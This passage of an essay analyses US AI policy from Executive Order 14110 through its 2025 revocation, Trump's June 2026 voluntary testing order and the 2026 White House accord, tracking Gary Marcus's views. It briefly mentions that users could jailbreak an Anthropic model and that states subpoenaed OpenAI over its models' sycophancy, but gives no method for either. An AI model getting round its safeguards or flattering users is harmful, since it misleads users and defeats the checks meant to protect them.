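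Still, a company can count operations before the model exists, which is a big advantage. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been built, and by then it may already be worth stealing. A sensible rule might use computation to decide which companies must report early, and tests to decide what else they must do. The order allowed for this, because the Secretary of Commerce could change the trigger at any time. But the rule the department proposed almost a year later kept the same figure for models, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out.

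### "Doesn't really have teeth"

Marcus does not seem to have written a second essay after the full text came out. The *Sitemap* of his newsletter shows that OpenAI's firing and rehiring of Sam Altman took up much of his November. He returned to the order in December, when Damon Beres, an editor at The Atlantic, asked him about it in an interview for *AI's 'Fog of War'*. Marcus said the White House had done the best it could within some constraints. The executive branch doesn't make law, he said, and the order "doesn't really have teeth".

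Marcus thought the order still lacked the main things he had asked the Senate for, including what he now called a "preflight" check before large releases. He called GPT-4 a dress rehearsal for more sophisticated AI and wanted the rules in place before that AI arrived.

This was harsher than his verdict in October, when he thought the order had some teeth, though probably not enough. The October verdict is more accurate, because companies could not legally ignore a properly made demand under the Defense Production Act, which gave the duty to report some force. But the order could not keep a dangerous product off the market, so his later verdict is also right if that is what having teeth means.

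Marcus also offered a good answer to the threshold problem in the interview. He told Beres that regulators might find a criterion for identifying the most dangerous models, but that it would probably change over time, so a group of scientists should develop and update it. The order already included part of this design, but it gave the job to a cabinet secretary with many other duties.

In the same conversation, Marcus suggested that generative AI might have reached a plateau, since Google had plenty of money and its new Gemini model was not much better than GPT-4. That guess was wrong, as models have improved enormously since then. Anthropic's figures show that many of them improved without crossing the 10^26 threshold, which strengthens his case for a criterion that experts keep revising.

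### Critics who wanted less

Other critics thought the order was far too strict. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called it an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" and warned that it would keep new companies out of the market. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran the Windows division at Microsoft, argued in his essay *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that the order was a premature political answer to technical problems nobody had yet shown to exist.

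NetChoice's warning is hard to justify as a complaint about the reporting duty, because a start-up that could afford a training run several times the size of GPT-4's could also afford someone to fill in the reports, and start-ups with smaller runs were exempt. Sinofsky's objection is stronger, because in 2023 there was little evidence that a language model could help anyone build a weapon. But the duty was largely a way to find out whether one could. If the tests had kept finding nothing, the government would have had a good reason to leave the companies alone.

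The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the order at length that week, defended the reporting requirements as modest. That seems right for section 4.2 as it stood, which required companies to tell the government what they were building and what their tests had found, but not to ask for permission.

The critics had a stronger case about the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, noted that the testing and reporting requirements drew their authority from "a Cold War–era law" on national defense. This also puzzled Marcus, who asked whether the requirements covered only defense purchases. If a president can use such a law to demand reports on commercial software, the limits of that power are unclear, and the Commerce Department could have lowered the reporting threshold to cover many more companies without asking Congress.

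## The 2025 revocation and the return to voluntary testing

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few hours after he returned to office. Republicans had promised to do so in a campaign pledge, quoted by Neowin, in which they called the order dangerous and complained that it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. Trump rescinded nearly 80 orders that day, and Axios (2025) reported that his administration had offered no text to replace this one.

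### What ended and what survived

The duty to report large models and their test results ended immediately. The permanent rule that the Commerce Department had proposed the previous September no longer had an order to implement. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, added that the revocation undid the infrastructure Biden had created for testing the most advanced models.

Federal agencies had already finished most of the order's other tasks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press story, they had written their reports and little was left to repeal. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace it.

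Trump's revocation removed more than the small number of unfinished tasks suggests. A completed report, such as the one on AI in schools, remains available after the order is revoked, but the duty to disclose future models ended with the order. That duty had put the most direct pressure on the leading developers.

*Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reported that Trump signed a second order on 23 January, which called for AI "free from ideological bias". It also told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, which put some of the finished work at risk too. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was fairly relaxed about this. He said in a statement, which MacKenzie published for the group, that the effect on agencies would depend on what Trump told them to do next, and that Trump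 could build on foundations dating back to an AI order from his first term.

The voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place because they had never depended on the order. The companies had said they would keep them until regulation covered much the same issues, which now seemed unlikely to happen soon. Federal policy on the largest models was roughly what it had been in August 2023.

### The case for revocation

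Supporters of the revocation mostly talked about speed. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that most of AI's problems require "an ability to innovate faster". The Washington Times (2025), which quoted him, noted that America's competitors were pressing ahead and that a Chinese firm had just announced new gains. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) that Biden's order was a one-size-fits-all measure that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told the Washington Examiner (*Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, 2025) that Biden had tried to "tightly monitor and control the design and governance of new models".

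Cochrane is right about the monitoring, but the reporting duty didn't let the government control a model's design or delay its release, so it can hardly have slowed American companies much. "One-size-fits-all" is also an odd description of a duty that exempted every developer below a very high threshold.

The argument about China is even weaker when applied to this duty. Companies had to report how they protected their model weights from theft, and rival governments are among the more likely to try to steal them. An administration worried about Chinese competition had a good reason to keep the requirement.

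A better argument for the revocation is that the order's light requirements might have become heavier. The Commerce Department could have lowered the reporting threshold, and regulators could have turned some of the order's guidelines into binding rules. A company planning several years ahead might reasonably have worried about this. Trump removed that worry, but he could have done so by freezing the threshold and keeping the reporting requirement.

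### Marcus after the election

Searches found no statement by Marcus on the revocation. Two months earlier, in an interview for Marketplace's *It's not too late to change the future of AI* (2024), published eight days after the election, he said that whatever hope there had been of regulating AI in the United States had "probably just diminished greatly".

Marcus blamed the technology companies as well as Trump. He told Marketplace that the companies had enormous wealth, fantastic lobbyists and easy access to Washington, so a reform might not happen even if everyone in government agreed on it. He therefore wanted citizens to refuse to use generative AI until companies offered something better.

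Marcus still wanted a federal AI agency, whichever party was in power. It would watch for harms such as cybercrime and work out how the country could get the most from AI, for instance by improving healthcare or getting rid of pointless work. The second job, which he had said much less about in the Senate, would appeal more to a government that cares mainly about innovation.

Later that month, Marcus wrote in his newsletter that he hoped the Trump administration would take AI regulation seriously. A reader asked, "Really?" Marcus replied, "and sensibly…"

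In November 2025, Marcus (2025) urged voters to call their representatives to stop the White House from going further and barring states from regulating AI. In a headline that began with "Mayday", he accused the White House of trying to get around Congress and crush states' rights. Trump still signed an order to limit state AI laws on 11 December. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, the order was meant to make way for a national framework, and the administration argued that state laws were paralysing the industry.

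A small company would find one national set of rules easier to follow than fifty. But the administration had scrapped the federal reporting duty eleven months earlier, and the national framework was still only a plan. If the states had to stop regulating before it took effect, almost nobody would be making rules for AI in the meantime.

### The June 2026 order

The administration then partly reversed course. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit advanced models for government testing before release. Marcus (2026) discussed the order eleven days later in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*.

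Marcus was pleased that the order existed at all. He had thought it "fantastic" when it came out that Trump was encouraging what Marcus calls preflight testing, and he still considered the order "genuinely a step in the right direction". In December 2023 he had complained that Biden's order lacked a preflight check, and the new order offered one, with government testers instead of the company's own staff. Trump's order came closer than Biden's to the independent testing Marcus had asked the Senate for.

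His first objection was that companies could ignore the invitation, which he thought defeated the purpose. Companies that expect to fail or are in the greatest hurry are the most likely to stay away, so a voluntary scheme may test the models that need it least. Companies do have some reasons to take part, because government experts may know about attacks that a company's own testers don't, and customers may ask why a company refused. Those reasons could be enough for a developer that sells to banks and hospitals, but they would matter less to one that gives its model away.

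He also objected that the testing was too narrow because it focused mainly on cybersecurity. A model could pass every test of whether it helps hackers and still encourage a delusional user or give a teenager terrible advice. Under Trump's order, as Marcus read it, companies did not have to consider such harms "even voluntarily".

### Florida's lawsuit

To show what the order missed, Marcus cited Florida's recent lawsuit against OpenAI, the first by a state. He quoted at length from the attorney general's complaint, which alleges a range of harms and something close to false advertising. He stressed that Florida is a Republican state, so this was not just Democrats complaining about Trump. He also said the risks were foreseeable and that he had pointed to most of them in his 2023 Senate testimony.

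Marcus doesn't examine whether the state can prove the allegations in its complaint, which OpenAI can contest, but his argument doesn't really depend on the state proving them. He uses the lawsuit as a list of things that might go wrong with a popular chatbot, and finds that the June order mostly wouldn't make anyone look for them before release.

But Biden's order also does poorly on this check, because its reporting requirement would have done little about Marcus's example of a chatbot psychiatrist. The Florida case therefore supports his earlier demand for a broad review much better than it supports restoring Executive Order 14110.

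Marcus thought states had little choice but to sue until the federal government did more. He mentioned that New York and several other states had just subpoenaed OpenAI for information about its advertising, its handling of health data, its dealings with children and elderly people, and its models' sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But states can only sue, he wrote, "after harms have been caused".

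That's largely true, but he makes the courts sound more passive than they are. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and one large judgment against OpenAI would get the attention of every other developer. The New York subpoena also shows that states can demand documents before proving that anyone was hurt. A false advertising claim doesn't have to wait for an injury either, because it depends on whether the company misled its customers.

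But deterrence works badly when a company can't tell what it will be liable for, and in AI this is still unclear. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Marcus told Marketplace that if it applied to AI, a company whose chatbot defamed somebody would automatically escape responsibility. The senators he met in 2023 didn't want that, but they hadn't passed a law to settle the question, and a company may prefer to take its chances in court. Prior review would at least make the company consider the harm before anybody suffers it.

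### The Commerce Department steps in

The night before Marcus published the essay, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led to the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. Although Marcus had spent three years demanding that government stand up to AI companies, he called the order bad policy and bad politics.

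By his account, the government panicked when Amazon showed it that users could jailbreak Fable (get around its safeguards). He found the reaction naive, because people can jailbreak essentially every system built on a large language model. The discovery wasn't new and probably wasn't specific to Anthropic. He thought officials had acted hastily and selectively, with little attention to the consequences, and that no industry can thrive under a government that looks "arbitrary and capricious".

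Marcus had little sympathy for Anthropic. He wrote that it had largely brought the trouble on itself by overselling its products and the danger they posed, and by repeatedly asking for export controls. Anthropic had kept warning that its technology might destroy civilisation, so it shouldn't have been too surprised when someone in government tried to restrict it.

Marcus's point about jailbreaks is only partly convincing. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The same jailbreak may be harmless on a weak chatbot and dangerous on a model that is very good at breaking into computers, so officials could reasonably worry about an old flaw in a new system. If every model has the flaw, that is a reason to test them all, which Marcus already supports.

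Marcus's reaction is also in some tension with his Senate testimony, in which he asked for an agency that could recall products after release. In June 2026 the government did more or less that, and he hated it, objecting to the procedure. He had imagined scientists reviewing evidence under rules that applied to everyone, but the Commerce Department acted overnight, apparently after one company demonstrated a weakness in another's product. In the essay, he asked for bipartisan, technically well-informed, calm and proactive oversight. He also repeated that the government must examine new models "likely to be massively deployed" for the full range of known risks before release.

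### The clause against licensing

The June order could not become such a system by itself, because one of its clauses rules out mandatory licensing. The clause may have little legal effect, since a president needs a statute to create a licensing system anyway. In practice, it gives companies assurance that the tests won't quietly become a condition of release.

People who support a clause like this can use AEI's arguments against Biden's order, that a single rule fits a varied industry badly and that the biggest companies will learn to influence whoever enforces it. Delay is also a problem, particularly in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers, so a slow licence would hold back defenders too. A voluntary test lets the government learn about a model without making everybody wait.

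The Commerce order came ten days after Trump signed the clause, and both sides of the licensing debate can cite it. Opponents can say it shows what officials do when they have the power to block a product, and that a licensing agency would do the same more often. Marcus's side can reply that ruling out licences did not stop the government from blocking a product, and only meant that it did so without agreed tests, a published standard or a regular way for the company to make its case first. I find the second argument stronger, but it depends on Congress designing an agency that is harder to rush than the Commerce Department was.

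### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies agreed to internal controls, board oversight, and internal and external audits. The external audits go beyond what the companies promised in 2023. The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly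 complained in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. No comment by Marcus on the accord has turned up.
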